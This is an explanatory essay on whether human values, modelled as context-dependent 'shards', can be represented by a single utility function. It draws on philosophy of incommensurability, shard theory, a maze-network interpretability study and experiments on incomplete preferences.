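# Can human values modelled as partly incommensurable shards be combined into one utility function?

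## What is being asked, and what do the terms mean?

Someone who owes a friend an evening but would also like to spend it at a concert has to choose between two things they value. Decision theory, the formal study of choice, usually models such a person with a utility function, which assigns one real number to each option so that the person prefers the option with the higher number. If a person has a utility function, comparing these numbers settles the choice between the friend and the concert, and every later choice between friendship and music. Many philosophers doubt that this is possible because they don't think friendship and music can be traded off at any fixed rate.

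Shard theory, which the AI alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, describes a person's values as shards. A shard is a set of learned influences on decisions that grew from similar past rewards and are most active in similar situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), gives friendship as an example. A friend's smile triggers a reward, and the thoughts that led to the reward, such as the decision to meet the friend, gain influence over later decisions.

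### Three things a utility function can be

The definition above comes from economic theory. In *Lessons from economics*, the philosopher John Broome explains that one thing has greater utility than another if and only if the person prefers it, so people's preferences maximise their utility by definition. The utility of a gamble must also equal its expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Functions that meet this requirement for the same person can differ only in their zero point and the size of their unit, as the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales do.

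Such a function can be a summary of choices. Suppose an observer records what the person chooses on every evening when they have to choose, and finds numbers that fit the record. The person may never have calculated anything. The same choices could have come from habit, or from several conflicting impulses that happened to settle into a consistent pattern.

A utility function can also be a rule that the agent follows, so that something in the person's mind, or in a machine's program, actually assigns a value to each option and selects the highest. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, calls this the mentalistic interpretation, on which utilities are psychologically real, and contrasts it with a behaviouristic one, on which they merely represent preferences. Philosophers typically hold the mentalistic view, but many economists do not. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology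 and the interpretation of decision theory*, sides with those economists. She argues that even someone who wants to explain choices by beliefs and desires should interpret the preferences in the model behaviourally. A person whose choices come from several separate influences might have a utility function in the behaviouristic sense but not in the mentalistic sense.

Finally, people often take utility to measure how good an option is. The history of the word encourages this. Broome (1999), in *‘Utility’*, traces it back to Jeremy Bentham, who used it for a thing's tendency to produce benefit or happiness. Later economists used it for the good produced, and the word then gained a further technical meaning. Broome thinks the overlap has done real damage. If expected utility measured a person's good, then one hour of a worthwhile activity for sure could be no better than an even chance of two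 hours or none, which is hard to believe. A person who prefers the sure hour is still an expected-utility maximiser. If utility is the square root of the number of hours, the sure hour scores 1 and the gamble about 0.71, although both offer one hour on average.

Kenneth Arrow made a related point in 1951, which Broome quotes with approval. If we square every number on a scale whose expected value predicts someone's choices, the same person now maximises the expected square root of the new numbers, and their choices stay the same. The first scale is more convenient, but the choices give it no special ethical standing. Proving that one function fits a person's choices therefore doesn't prove that the function weighs friendship and music correctly.

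### Ways for values to trade poorly

People who say that two values "do not trade" can mean different things, and some of these are much harder to represent with a utility function than others.

Calling values incommensurable may mean that they have no common unit, so that no scale can measure both an amount of friendship and an amount of music. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, recommends reserving the word for this case. She traces it to the Pythagoreans, who discovered that no ratio of whole numbers relates the diagonal of a square to its side, although the diagonal is longer. Similarly, a person might rank an evening with a friend above a concert but be unable to say by how much, or be able to give only a rough range. (The Greek precedent is awkward for believers in incommensurability, since mathematicians later put both lengths on a single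 scale, the real numbers.) The claim may be only that no single unit measures all values, in which case friendship and music could still share a unit that neither shares with justice, or it may be the stronger claim that no two values share a unit.

Two options are incomparable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Chang insists that a claim of incomparability must specify the respect in which the comparison fails. Two paintings may be incomparable in beauty, for example, even though one has the higher market value. Incomparable options cannot be placed on a common cardinal scale, so it is easy to confuse lacking a common unit with lacking a ranking, but options without a common unit can still be ranked.

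The literature does not use these terms consistently. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Incommensurable Values*, uses "incommensurable" for options that are neither better, worse nor equally good, which the previous paragraph called incomparable. An older version, *Incommensurable Values* (2007, revised 2021), used the word for the lack of a cardinal scale, as Chang does. Chang applies "incomparable" more narrowly, because she believes that some options that are neither better, worse nor equally good stand in a fourth relation, parity, and so remain comparable.

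A third complaint is that one value always wins. In *Well-Being* (1986), James Griffin called this trumping, where any amount of one value, however small, outranks every amount of the other, however large. On a strict view of promises, for example, the debt to the friend determines how to spend the evening, however good the orchestra is. Trumping leaves the ranking clear but rules out an exchange rate, the amount of one value that makes up for losing one unit of another, because no amount of music would make up for the unmet debt.

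Griffin's weaker form is discontinuity. Either enough of one value outranks any amount of the other, or, once a person has enough of one value, any amount of the other outranks any more of the first. Chang's example compares the use of one's limbs with chocolate. Perhaps no amount of chocolate could make up for losing the use of a large toe, but a very large amount could make up for some smaller loss. The ethical view that a duty holds until the stakes are catastrophic has a similar structure.

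Discontinuity can coexist with exact measurement, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. For example, each unit of friendship could count for 1 and *m* units of music for *m*/(1 + *m*). Nine units of music then count for 0.9 and ninety-nine for 0.99, and the total never reaches 1. One unit of friendship therefore outranks any amount of music, although half a unit ranks below two units of music. Every option still has a precise number. Griffin would not have accepted this as the general explanation, because he thought enough of one thing could outrank any amount of another even when further amounts of the second kept their full value.

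A person may also refuse to consider the trade. Joseph Raz imagined someone who is indignant at being offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. In Raz's view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in its older text, believing that companionship and money cannot be exchanged is part of what qualifies a person to have that kind of relationship. He does not think the indignation shows that companionship is worth more than money, because then anyone who chose the money would be acting against reason, and he denies that they are. Chang doubts that this is incomparability. Incomparability holds equally in both directions, but people who would not sell a friendship for money might gladly give up money to have one. She therefore reads these cases as discontinuity, with friendship as the higher good.

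Some evidence suggests that refusal feels different from a hard comparison. Jane Beattie and Sema Barlas reported in 2001 that participants tended to choose goods such as friendship over goods that people buy and sell, and that choices between such goods and money were the easiest. They thought participants were following a rule without working out a trade-off. Other explanations are possible, but an easy choice is at least a poor sign that the options are incomparable.

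None of these conditions follows from value pluralism, the view that there are several values which reduce neither to one another nor to a single "supervalue". Suppose a person cares about friendship and music, treats neither as a means to the other, and always counts a unit of one as equal in importance to a unit of the other. The person has two values and a complete ranking, with no trumping, discontinuity or refusal. Bernard Williams, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006), called the assumption that two considerations can be weighed only by reference to a common one "at once very powerful and utterly baseless". He observed that aesthetic considerations can weigh against economic ones without both being instances of a third thing. Griffin likewise held that there can be a "super-scale" without a super-value, and proposed worth to one's life as the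 scale.

Critics reply that worth to one's life looks like a supervalue under another name. This objection has some force against Griffin's proposal, but it still does not follow that a person with many values has no exchange rate between them. A total can represent how a person ranks combinations of friendship and music without being another thing the person wants.

Being unable to spend the same evening in two places also does not by itself show poor trading, and neither does regret after a correct choice. A person can know that the friend came first, act on it, and still regret missing the concert.

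### Friendship and music in numbers

An example with three options, each scored for friendship and then for music, makes "partly incommensurable" precise. Option A, an evening with a friend and a little background music, scores (8, 2). Option B, a concert after a brief call to the friend, scores (3, 7). Option A+, which is A with slightly better company, scores (8.5, 2).

Now give friendship a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and give music the remaining 1 − *w*. A weight is the number that multiplies a value's score before the scores are added. The totals are:

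- A: 8*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 6*w*
- A+: 8.5*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 6.5*w*
- B: 3*w* + 7(1 − *w*) = 7 − 4*w*

A and B are equally good when 2 + 6*w* = 7 − 4*w*, that is, at *w* = 0.5. With the weight fixed there, the small improvement from A to A+ puts A+ ahead of B.

Suppose instead that nothing in the person's values singles out 0.5, and that every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is admissible. Under a natural rule, one option is better than another only if it scores higher at every admissible weight, and two options are equally good only if they tie at every one.

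| Option | *w* = 0.4 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (8, 2) | 4.4 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| A+ (8.5, 2) | 4.6 | 5.25 | 5.9 |
| B (3, 7) | 5.4 | 5.0 | 4.6 |

A+ beats A throughout. B beats both at 0.4 and loses to both at 0.6, so it is unranked against either. A and B are not tied, because the extra half unit of friendship in A+ would then have ranked it above B.

The range of weights is also a range of exchange rates. At weight *w*, it takes *w*/(1 − *w*) units of music to make up for one lost unit of friendship, or about 0.67 units at the bottom of the range and 1.5 at the top. Gaining four units of music for one of friendship, by moving from A to (7, 6), is therefore an improvement at every admissible weight, while giving up five units of friendship for two of music, by moving from A to (3, 4), is always a loss. The move from A to B trades five units for five, which is an improvement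 at some admissible weights and a loss at others, so the person's values don't determine whether to make it. The two values are "partly" incommensurable because they settle some trades but not others. If the range were narrowed to a single weight, every trade would be settled. If it were widened to every weight strictly between 0 and 1, one option would rank above another only when it was at least as good on both values and better on one.

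Wlodek Rabinowicz's analysis of value, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has much the same structure. On his account, one thing is better than another when reason requires a person to prefer it, and the two are on a par when reason permits either preference. Each admissible weight can stand for one permitted set of preferences. Other philosophers would say that the range reflects ignorance of a true weight, or vagueness in the word "better", and the arithmetic is compatible with all three interpretations. The weights also have meaning only relative to the units. If the same person had scored music out of twenty and doubled every music score, A and B would tie at a weight of two thirds.

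Using a weight of 0.5 everywhere would give this person a utility function. It would keep every ranking on which the admissible weights agree and add others, such as A+ over B. So a single function can plainly exist in this example, though values that trump each other are a harder case. It is less clear whether anything favours adopting this function, since a weight of 0.45 would keep the same agreed rankings but put B above A+, and the example gives no reason to reject it. A third question is whether the function's rankings are acceptable. At 0.5, eleven units of music with no friendship score 5.5 and beat A, and eleven units of friendship with no music beat B. A weight of 0.6 only raises the amount of music needed to beat A to a little over fourteen units.

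## How do shards form, and why would they trade poorly?

The picture of values as shards is older than shard theory. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence and rationality, wrote in *Thou Art Godshatter* that one utility function had "splintered into a thousand shards of desire". He was explaining why people care about so many things when natural selection favours only inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of its genes that an organism leaves behind, including those its relatives carry. Animals evolved reward signals for things that went with reproduction at the time, such as sugary food, sex and strong alliances. They could not have pursued fitness itself, because no early animal could work out that eating fat now would help it survive the winter and breed, and nobody had the concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century. When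 human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get the things their reward signals favoured, and people still want these things where they no longer serve reproduction, as with chocolate or sex with birth control.

Yudkowsky does not discuss exchange rates between desires, but his account of how desires evolved suggests why those rates might be unreliable. Sugar and friendship can both be measured by how much they add to an animal's expected number of descendants, and selection favours animals that trade the two at roughly the rate this measure implies. But no animal ever made that calculation. People inherited the separate desires, at strengths that led to tolerable trades in the distant past, and someone choosing between a friend and a concert has no reason to consider how many descendants each would add.

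Pope and Turner also speak of shards, but they think most values form within a single lifetime. In their theory, evolution supplies some crude reward circuits, and learning builds a person's values on top of them. They differ from Yudkowsky partly in emphasis, because he also thought that evolution worked through rewards and left much of the detail to learning.

### From a reflex to a bid

The theory rests on three assumptions about the brain. One is that the brain learns most of its circuits from scratch. Pope and Turner assume that local connections in the cortex start out random, much like those in an artificial neural network. Genes can lay out the large-scale wiring and influence how the random connections form, but they do not specify concepts such as "friend" or "death". A hardwired fear of death would need a circuit connected to the neurons that represent death, but those neurons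 take on that role during learning, so the genome could not have specified their location in advance.

Pope and Turner also assume that the brain does self-supervised learning, meaning it constantly predicts what will come next and corrects itself when a prediction fails. This gives a person a world model, a set of expectations about what exists and what leads to what. The remaining assumption is that the brain does reinforcement learning. When a reward circuit fires, the brain strengthens the thoughts and actions that came before, making them more likely in similar situations. In CHAI's example of the friend's smile, the strengthened thoughts might include the decision to tell a joke.

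Pope and Turner's main example is a baby with a hard-wired circuit that gives a reward whenever she tastes sugar while hungry. She happens to pick up a pouch of juice and sip from it, and the reward makes her more likely to reach for a pouch the next time one is in front of her. So far this is only a reflex, so a pouch behind her back doesn't affect what she does.

Later she has the beginnings of a world model, which can represent a juice pouch she can't see. One day she turns around, sees the pouch, and grabs it by reflex. The reward now strengthens the turn as well as the grab in situations where she believes there is juice behind her. After many such events, that belief alone is enough to make her turn around and grab the pouch.

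Eventually she can plan by imagining several courses of action and predicting where each would lead. The juice shard consists of all the influences that grew out of those rewards. When it is active, it makes her more likely to carry out plans that end in juice, and Pope and Turner call this push a bid. Other shards are active at the same time, perhaps one that grew from being with her parents, and Pope and Turner write that she "somehow" has to arrive at one coherent plan. They offer bidding as a useful way to view this process and do not claim to have found it in the brain.

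Neuroscientists describe a simpler arrangement of this kind in the lamprey, a parasitic fish. Several regions of its brain each control one behaviour, such as fleeing or building a nest, and each sends a signal to a structure called the striatum, which lets only the strongest through. When a predator is near, the signal for fleeing becomes very strong. A fish cannot flee and build a nest at once, so it makes sense for one signal to override the others. A person planning an evening can mix friendship and music in different amounts, so adding the bids is more natural in that case. Pope and Turner do not give a formula for either way of combining bids.

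Shards all grew from reward, but under shard theory it doesn't follow that they share a common unit. The forum contributor LawrenceC condensed the theory into nine theses, which *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* reproduces. One is that shards generally care about things in the agent's world model, rather than sensations or maximising reward. For example, the baby's shard makes her seek juice. Past rewards explain why the shard exists and how strong it is, but she isn't trying to get reward and doesn't compare plans by how much of it they would bring.

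Another thesis is that value formation depends heavily on the path it takes. Two children with identical reward circuits could therefore grow up with different exchange rates between friendship and music, because one met a good teacher early or had a lonely year at school. An engineer who knew everything about the circuits could not work out the correct rate from them.

### Why the exchange rate moves

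A shard's influence depends on the situation. Turner, for example, says he is more inclined to make plans with his friends when he is already with them. His friendship shard has the most influence then because past rewards came while he was in their company.

The two evenings from the earlier example, A = (8, 2) with the friend and B = (3, 7) at the concert, show the effect on trade-offs. Suppose the bids add up and each shard's strength is the weight on its score. While the friend is in the room, friendship has a weight of 0.6 and music 0.4, so A wins by 5.6 to 4.6 and the person decides to spend Friday with the friend. An hour later the person is at home at the piano, the weights have swapped, and B wins by 5.4 to 4.4. The exchange rate has moved from one end of the earlier range to the other, although neither evening has changed.

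No fixed weight gives both results, because the ranking of A and B reverses at 0.5. A more complicated formula would not help, because any function that assigns each evening a single number would have to give A a number both higher and lower than B's.

A function can avoid the contradiction by assigning numbers to pairs of an option and a context, so that A-with-the-friend-present gets 5.6 and A-at-the-piano gets 4.4. But such a function exists for any behaviour in which the person chooses only one option in each context, because it can give the chosen option 1 and every other option 0. Its existence is therefore no evidence of what the person values. The numbers also cannot be compared across contexts. Multiplying both piano totals by ten would leave the predicted choices unchanged, so the fact that 5.6 is more than 5.4 does not show that the friend matters more. A person at an office desk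 on Monday, planning Friday evening, has neither friend nor piano nearby, and the function cannot rank the options until somebody adds a third context with its own weights.

Sometimes the context does belong in the description of the option. An umbrella does more good in the rain, so someone who takes one only on wet days hasn't changed their exchange rate between staying dry and having their hands free. Likewise, if practising beforehand made the concert more enjoyable, B's music score should rise while the weights stay the same. In the example, however, only the weights change. An observer who sees only choices may be unable to tell these cases apart, but the person might be able to. When asked on a dry day, the umbrella owner still agrees that it is worth carrying in the rain, whereas the pianist, when asked at the friend's house, may well think that choosing the concert was a mistake.

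Pope and Turner use the same mechanism to explain why people more readily help those nearby. In the philosopher Peter Singer's comparison, most people would ruin an expensive pair of shoes to rescue a child drowning in front of them, but few would give the same money to save a child far away. On Pope and Turner's account, a person's concern for children grew mainly out of face-to-face encounters, in which helping a child led to a smile and the smile to a reward. Seeing a child drowning resembles those encounters much more than reading a charity's letter does, so it activates the shard more strongly. Scope insensitivity, the tendency to offer hardly more to save many lives than to save a few, has a similar explanation. The shard grew from helping one person or a few, and a larger number in the letter does not make the imagined scene much more like those occasions.

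A utility function can easily represent a bid that barely grows with the number of lives by using a curve that flattens out, like the one for music in the earlier example of discontinuity. It can also easily include distance if the person thinks that nearby lives matter more. It is harder to represent people who believe that distance is irrelevant but still give up the shoes in one case and keep the money in the other. Neither the weak response to numbers nor the effect of distance is strong evidence for shard theory, because people already knew about both and there are rival explanations, such as fear of what bystanders will think or doubt about whether the charity will spend the money well.

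Shifting weights alone do not make friendship and music incommensurable, because in each of the two contexts the person has an exact weight and a complete ranking, and so is never undecided. At the piano, they prefer B even to the improved evening A+, but with the friend present they prefer both A and A+ to B.

Partial incommensurability also requires that, when the person steps back and considers both contexts, the weights of 0.4 and 0.6 are both legitimate and nothing in the person's values favours either weight or a compromise. If every weight in between is legitimate too, we get the range of admissible weights from the earlier example, in which A and B are unranked. Shard theory suggests how such a range could arise, but it does not show that a person would keep the range after reflection, or that there is no stable rate behind the shifting choices that a careful experiment could find.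 A situation unlike anything in the person's past might also leave the shards without any definite strength, but without a rule for the strength of bids, the theory cannot predict when this would happen.

### Genes, friendship and the brain

In *The heritability of human values*, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller called shard theory a relatively "blank slate" view and used research on twins and adopted children to challenge its assumption that the brain learns its values almost from scratch. Heritability is the share of a trait's variation within a population that is associated with genetic differences. A 2015 analysis of 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins found an average heritability of 0.49, while growing up in the same family typically had a negligible effect. Miller puts the heritability of political values at about 40%. He adds that heritability tends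 to increase with age, whereas he would expect it to fall if genes only set up the reward system before birth and experience did the rest.

Pope replied that the theory is about how genes influence values and makes no strong prediction about how much. He guessed that genes explain about half of the variation. People can inherit different reward circuits, as foxes must have done for breeders to be able to domesticate them. The circuits also operate throughout life, so their effects can accumulate. An artificial reinforcement learning system behaves randomly at first, and its behaviour increasingly reflects the reward function as training continues. Turner pointed out that mathematical ability also appears to be heritable, although he doubts that the genome contains any mathematics. Another participant in the discussion of *The heritability of human values* thought that even an inborn tendency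 to fear death specifically would presumably have to work indirectly, through learning.

These replies answer the objection that heritable values refute the theory, but they also make the theory harder to test. If it fits almost any level of heritability, it gains little support from the level researchers find. Pope also argues that a genome of three billion base pairs is too small to specify a whole brain. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a short program can generate a complicated structure, and regular features of the environment, such as gravity or the presence of other people, can supply what the genes leave out.

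Whether a drive is inborn or learned matters less for exchange rates than one might expect. An inborn drive that is strong near food and weak elsewhere makes trade-offs vary with the situation, just as a learned one does. The lamprey's urge to flee, whatever its origin, varies with the predator's distance. With a learned drive, the relevant situations come from the individual's own past, so one person's music shard is strongest at a piano and another's in a church.

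The arithmetic also assumed that friendship and music each have their own score. This is doubtful if, as Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2025) argues in *Ah Motiva 2*, a human value is not a separable part of the mind. A friendship includes the habit of noticing the friend in the street and the skills a person regularly uses in the friend's company. If a person lost everything they merely knew about a friend, they might still feel warmth when the two met, but it would probably fade without their old ways of being together. Even a liking for blueberries depends on hands that can pick them and eyes that have learned to find them.

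Pope and Turner define a shard by its history, as a set of influences that similar rewards produced, so its parts may lie anywhere in the brain. But this definition leaves open where one shard ends and the next begins. If two friends play duets every week, the same rewards strengthen both the friendship and the love of music, and some of the same habits belong to each. Raising the music score of an evening then changes what the friendship is worth that evening, so adding two separately weighted scores gives the wrong total. A utility function could still assign a number to the evening as a whole, but no single weight would express how much friendship counts against music.

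Benson-Tilsen states the claim firmly only for human values as they are now. He allows that people can partly separate a value from the rest of their mind, for instance by writing down that someone is a good friend and later trusting the note.

The psychology of learning supports the theory in part. In *Shard Theory*, ErisApprentice (2024) compared it with research on people and animals and found that its emphasis on context fits well with conditioning, in which an animal learns to respond to a cue. But the theory leaves out top-down influences on learning, which may make values less local. Suppose a person decides after a funeral to take friendship more seriously. If this raises the weight they give friendship both at the piano and at the friend's house, the exchange rates in the two places will tend to move together. An answer in the forum discussion *What should we think about shard theory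 in light of chain-of-thought agents?* calls the theory "dangerously incomplete" and better suited to animals than to the motives of adult humans.

The neuroscience remains speculative. Nobody has located the friendship shard in a human brain or measured the strength of a bid. Pope and Turner present the story of the baby as a plausible mechanism and don't claim that anyone has observed it step by step. This uncertainty matters most for the weights of 0.6 and 0.4, which didn't come from an experiment and only illustrate what would follow if shards behaved as the theory suggests.

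### Two goals in a small network

Researchers can inspect an artificial network much more closely than a brain. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues examined a 3.5-million-parameter network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. When Mini and colleagues placed it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, so one kind of reward seemed to have produced two goals.

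The team took about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner split at some square, and tried to predict whether the network would go to the cheese or the corner. They used only the distance between the cheese and the corner, the number of steps from the split to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese. Their predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese", so using the three distances removed a little over a third of the errors.

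The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the network's choice even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps. A network with a fixed exchange rate between cheese and corner might well go for the cheese more often when it was fewer steps away, but cheese on the other side of a wall can be close in a straight line and still take many steps to reach. The researchers concluded that seeing the cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it, much as the piano activates the love of music in the example. The results were mostly consistent across more than a dozen networks trained with the cheese in different regions.

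Mini and colleagues then found eleven channels, out of 128 at one stage of the network's processing, whose activity tracked the position of the cheese. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. The network's most likely move at the split changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. By raising just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage, they could often send the network to a spot they chose. Moving the cheese itself worked better, which suggests that the network had other cheese-seeking circuits the team had not found.

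Turner later described the study as evidence that trained systems develop several shards that depend on the situation. The study supports that claim, and it also shows that a goal can be spread over many parts of a network and still be distinct enough to manipulate. But the result is old and comes from a very small system, and the two goals did not come from two kinds of reward, as friendship and music might. The study also doesn't rule out a utility function that counts straight-line distance as part of the outcome. Such a function would fit the choices, but it would be as uninformative as one over pairs of evenings and contexts.

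More recent work touches on shard theory only indirectly. *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a model of behaviour in which the context, including the agent's memories, activates the ten values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values to different degrees. The probability of each action then depends on both the context and the activated values. This structure resembles that of shard theory, but the designers built in the context-dependence, so the model is not evidence that people work this way.

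The preprint *Incoherent Values?* tests whether large language models have consistent preferences by looking for cycles in which a model prefers A+ to A, A to B, and B to A+. It concludes that the models are still some way from fully coherent. The person with the friend and the piano would produce the same cycle, because they prefer A+ to A everywhere, A to B with the friend present, and B to A+ at the piano. Yet their preferences contain no cycle within either context. A change of context between questions, such as a change in wording, can therefore produce a cycle, so researchers would have to hold the context fixed before concluding that the values themselves conflict.

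## Do people's values really resist trade, or are the exchange rates only hard to see?

Someone who weighs friendship and music differently at the friend's house than at the piano might still have a settled exchange rate between them when thinking it over calmly. Joseph Raz's example of two careers is the best-known reason to doubt this. Someone could become a successful lawyer or a successful clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equally good either, because a slight improvement to the legal career would not settle the choice.

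### The small-improvement argument

Let A be the legal career, B the musical career, and A+ the legal career with two more days of holiday. What Ruth Chang calls the small-improvement argument has three premises:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.

If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B, so A+ would be better than B. The third premise rules this out. So the two careers are not equally good, and by the first premise neither is better.

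The choice between the evening with the friend and the concert fits the same pattern if every weight on friendship from 0.4 to 0.6 is admissible. A large enough improvement to the evening with the friend would settle the choice. If that evening scored 2 for music and more than 10.5 for friendship, it would beat the concert at every admissible weight.

The argument also works for preferences, and that version is older. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and Duncan Luce stated it fully in 1958, crediting Howard Raiffa. A person has a preferential gap if they have no preference between A and B, and still have none after either is slightly improved. An indifferent person would take the improved option. These gaps hold between particular options, not between kinds of good. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) illustrates this with a shopper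 who cannot rank three apples and four oranges against one apple and seven oranges. The same shopper may easily rank other baskets of the same fruit.

The reasoning relies on transitivity, the rule that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. Raleigh shows in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* that someone could give up this rule and keep completeness, the assumption that of any two options, one is better or they are equal. A and A+ would then both be equal to B, and A+ would still be better than A. Raleigh concludes that the argument cannot establish incomparability without a separate reason to trust transitivity more than completeness. But giving up transitivity does not help anyone who wants a utility function, because the function would have to give A and A+ the same number as B, even though A+ is better than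 A.

### Four explanations of the same case

Raz accepted the conclusion as it stands and held that the careers are incomparable. If he is right, no utility function can represent how they rank. A function that gives law (A) and music (B) different numbers ranks one above the other, and a function that gives them the same number ranks A+ above B, so either way it contradicts a premise. A function can still keep every ranking that holds, as a weight of 0.5 does for the two evenings, but it has to add others that don't.

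Donald Regan thought that such cases only look incomparable. He held that if we specify any two things in enough detail, either one is better or they have precisely the same value, though he called comparability his "working hypothesis". On his view, the two careers have a definite ranking, but the person choosing between them doesn't know it. This explains why the holiday doesn't help, since someone with only a rough idea of how two careers compare learns very little from a tiny change to one. Regan's view is less convincing for matters of taste. Someone who has just drunk a cup of coffee and a cup of tea, and cannot say which was nicer, does not obviously lack any information. If Regan is right, a single function can represent the ranking (unless some values trump others), and the range from 0.4 to 0.6 describes the person's uncertainty about it.

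John Broome's explanation is that the word "better" is vague. He imagined a row of legal careers, from very bad to excellent, and compared each with the same musical career. The best legal careers are better than the musical one and the worst are worse, but for some in between, neither seems true. Raz would say that for these, "the legal career is better" and "the musical career is better" are both false. Broome says that they are neither true nor false, much as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald.

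Broome's case depends on the collapsing principle, which says that if it is false that B is better than A, and not false that A is better than B, then it is true that A is better than B. Suppose it is false in the middle of the zone that either career is better, and the zone's upper edge is blurred. For a legal career near that edge, it is false that music is better but not quite false that the law is better. The principle then implies that the law is better, so the edge is not blurred. The zone must therefore have perfectly sharp edges, which is hard to believe, or be vague throughout. Several philosophers have offered counterexamples to the principle. Others defend the vagueness reading because it is simpler. Almost everyone accepts that evaluative words are vague, so there may be no need for a separate relation of incomparability.

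On the vagueness reading, there are many candidate utility functions rather than none. Each weight between 0.4 and 0.6 makes "better" precise in a different way and gives a complete ranking, but no fact determines which weight is right.

Chang thinks that the careers are comparable in a fourth way, parity, and she argues for it by comparing the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their fields are too different for them to be equally creative. She considers a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart, and therefore comparable with him. Chang holds that a small difference of a single kind cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, and concludes that Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Critics question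 the step about small differences, which resembles the old puzzle in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap.

A single utility function can't represent parity any better than it can represent incomparability, because one real number can only be higher than, lower than or equal to another. But a set of utility functions can represent parity, as the range of weights does on Rabinowicz's account. Some philosophers also use parity to resist the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that, however many excellent lives there are, enough lives barely worth living would outweigh them.

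### Asking people to compare

All four explanations fit the same answers to the three comparisons, so asking people about careers can show whether they give those answers, but not which explanation is right. Messerli and Reuter (2017), in *Hard Cases of Comparison*, gave participants short descriptions of hard and easy choices. Two extra days of holiday should be enough to decide an easy choice, such as one between two equally appealing law firms. Participants distinguished the two kinds of choice, and a significant majority gave the pattern of answers the argument describes.

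If two days of holiday decide between law firms in the easy cases, they are not too small to notice, so we can't dismiss the hard cases by saying that people overlooked the difference. Messerli and Reuter say the participants violate transitivity, but they violate only a demanding version of it, which requires A+ to be better than B whenever A+ is better than A and B is not better than A. A person with a preferential gap breaks that version without ever preferring A+ to A, A to B and B to A+.

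They also tried to test whether the options in hard cases are strictly incomparable. Suppose one person would choose law for two extra days of holiday and another would require six. If the careers are strictly incomparable, they reasoned, people choose law only to get the holiday, so those who care most about holidays should require the fewest extra days. If the careers are roughly comparable, as on Chang's view, there should be little connection between how much people care about holidays and how many days they require. Their results favoured rough comparability in some hard cases.

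This inference is doubtful, because rough comparability can predict the same connection. At a weight of 0.4, the evening with the friend scores one point less than the concert, so it must gain more than one point to win at every admissible weight. Suppose the evening with the friend comes with extra days off work. If each day is worth 0.1 points, the person needs more than ten days, but if each is worth 0.2, more than five are enough. A person who values days off more therefore needs fewer of them, even though the two evenings were roughly comparable before any days were added.

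### Gaps in choices between gambles

Economists prefer to study choices that have consequences. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2015), participants could win 15 euros by drawing a ball of their chosen colour, red or black, from one of two urns. Each urn held 100 balls. Participants knew the mixture in the first urn, which went from all red to all black in steps of five balls over 21 decisions. Only the colleague who had filled the second urn knew its mixture. In each decision, participants could choose an urn or say they were indifferent, in which case a fair random device chose for them.

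Someone who thinks the second urn gives a 50% chance of winning should be indifferent at most once, when the first urn gives the same chance. About half of the participants chose the "indifferent" option several times. Hardly anyone did this when the second urn was replaced by a sure payment, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Cettolin and Riedl inferred that many participants had no single estimate of the odds, and so had no preference between the urns over a range of decisions.

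A person with complete preferences may also like to leave the choice to chance, because this hedges against the unknown urn. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019) reports a further experiment to separate the two explanations. Among participants of the kind whose choices needed explaining, about half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete and about a third as if they liked randomising, while the behaviour of the rest fitted both. So roughly a quarter of all participants showed gaps in their preferences that a taste for randomising does not explain. But these gaps concern the odds of winning money, and someone could have them and still trade friendship for music at an exact rate.

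Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, tried to separate uncertainty about odds from uncertainty about tastes. Their 639 main participants compared pairs of gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $14 if it was not a verb and $2 if it was. Participants could rank either gamble higher, rank the two equally, or say they did not know how they ranked them. An algorithm estimated each person's preferences from the answers and used them to pick a gamble for that person in a later choice. It ignored "don't know" answers, so participants had a reason to give one when a guess might distort its estimate.

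Thirty-nine per cent of participants answered "don't know" at least once, but that answer was given in only about 3% of all comparisons. Those who gave it did so 3.3 times in 50 on average, and the highest count was 17. The participants' preferences were therefore nearly complete, with small gaps.

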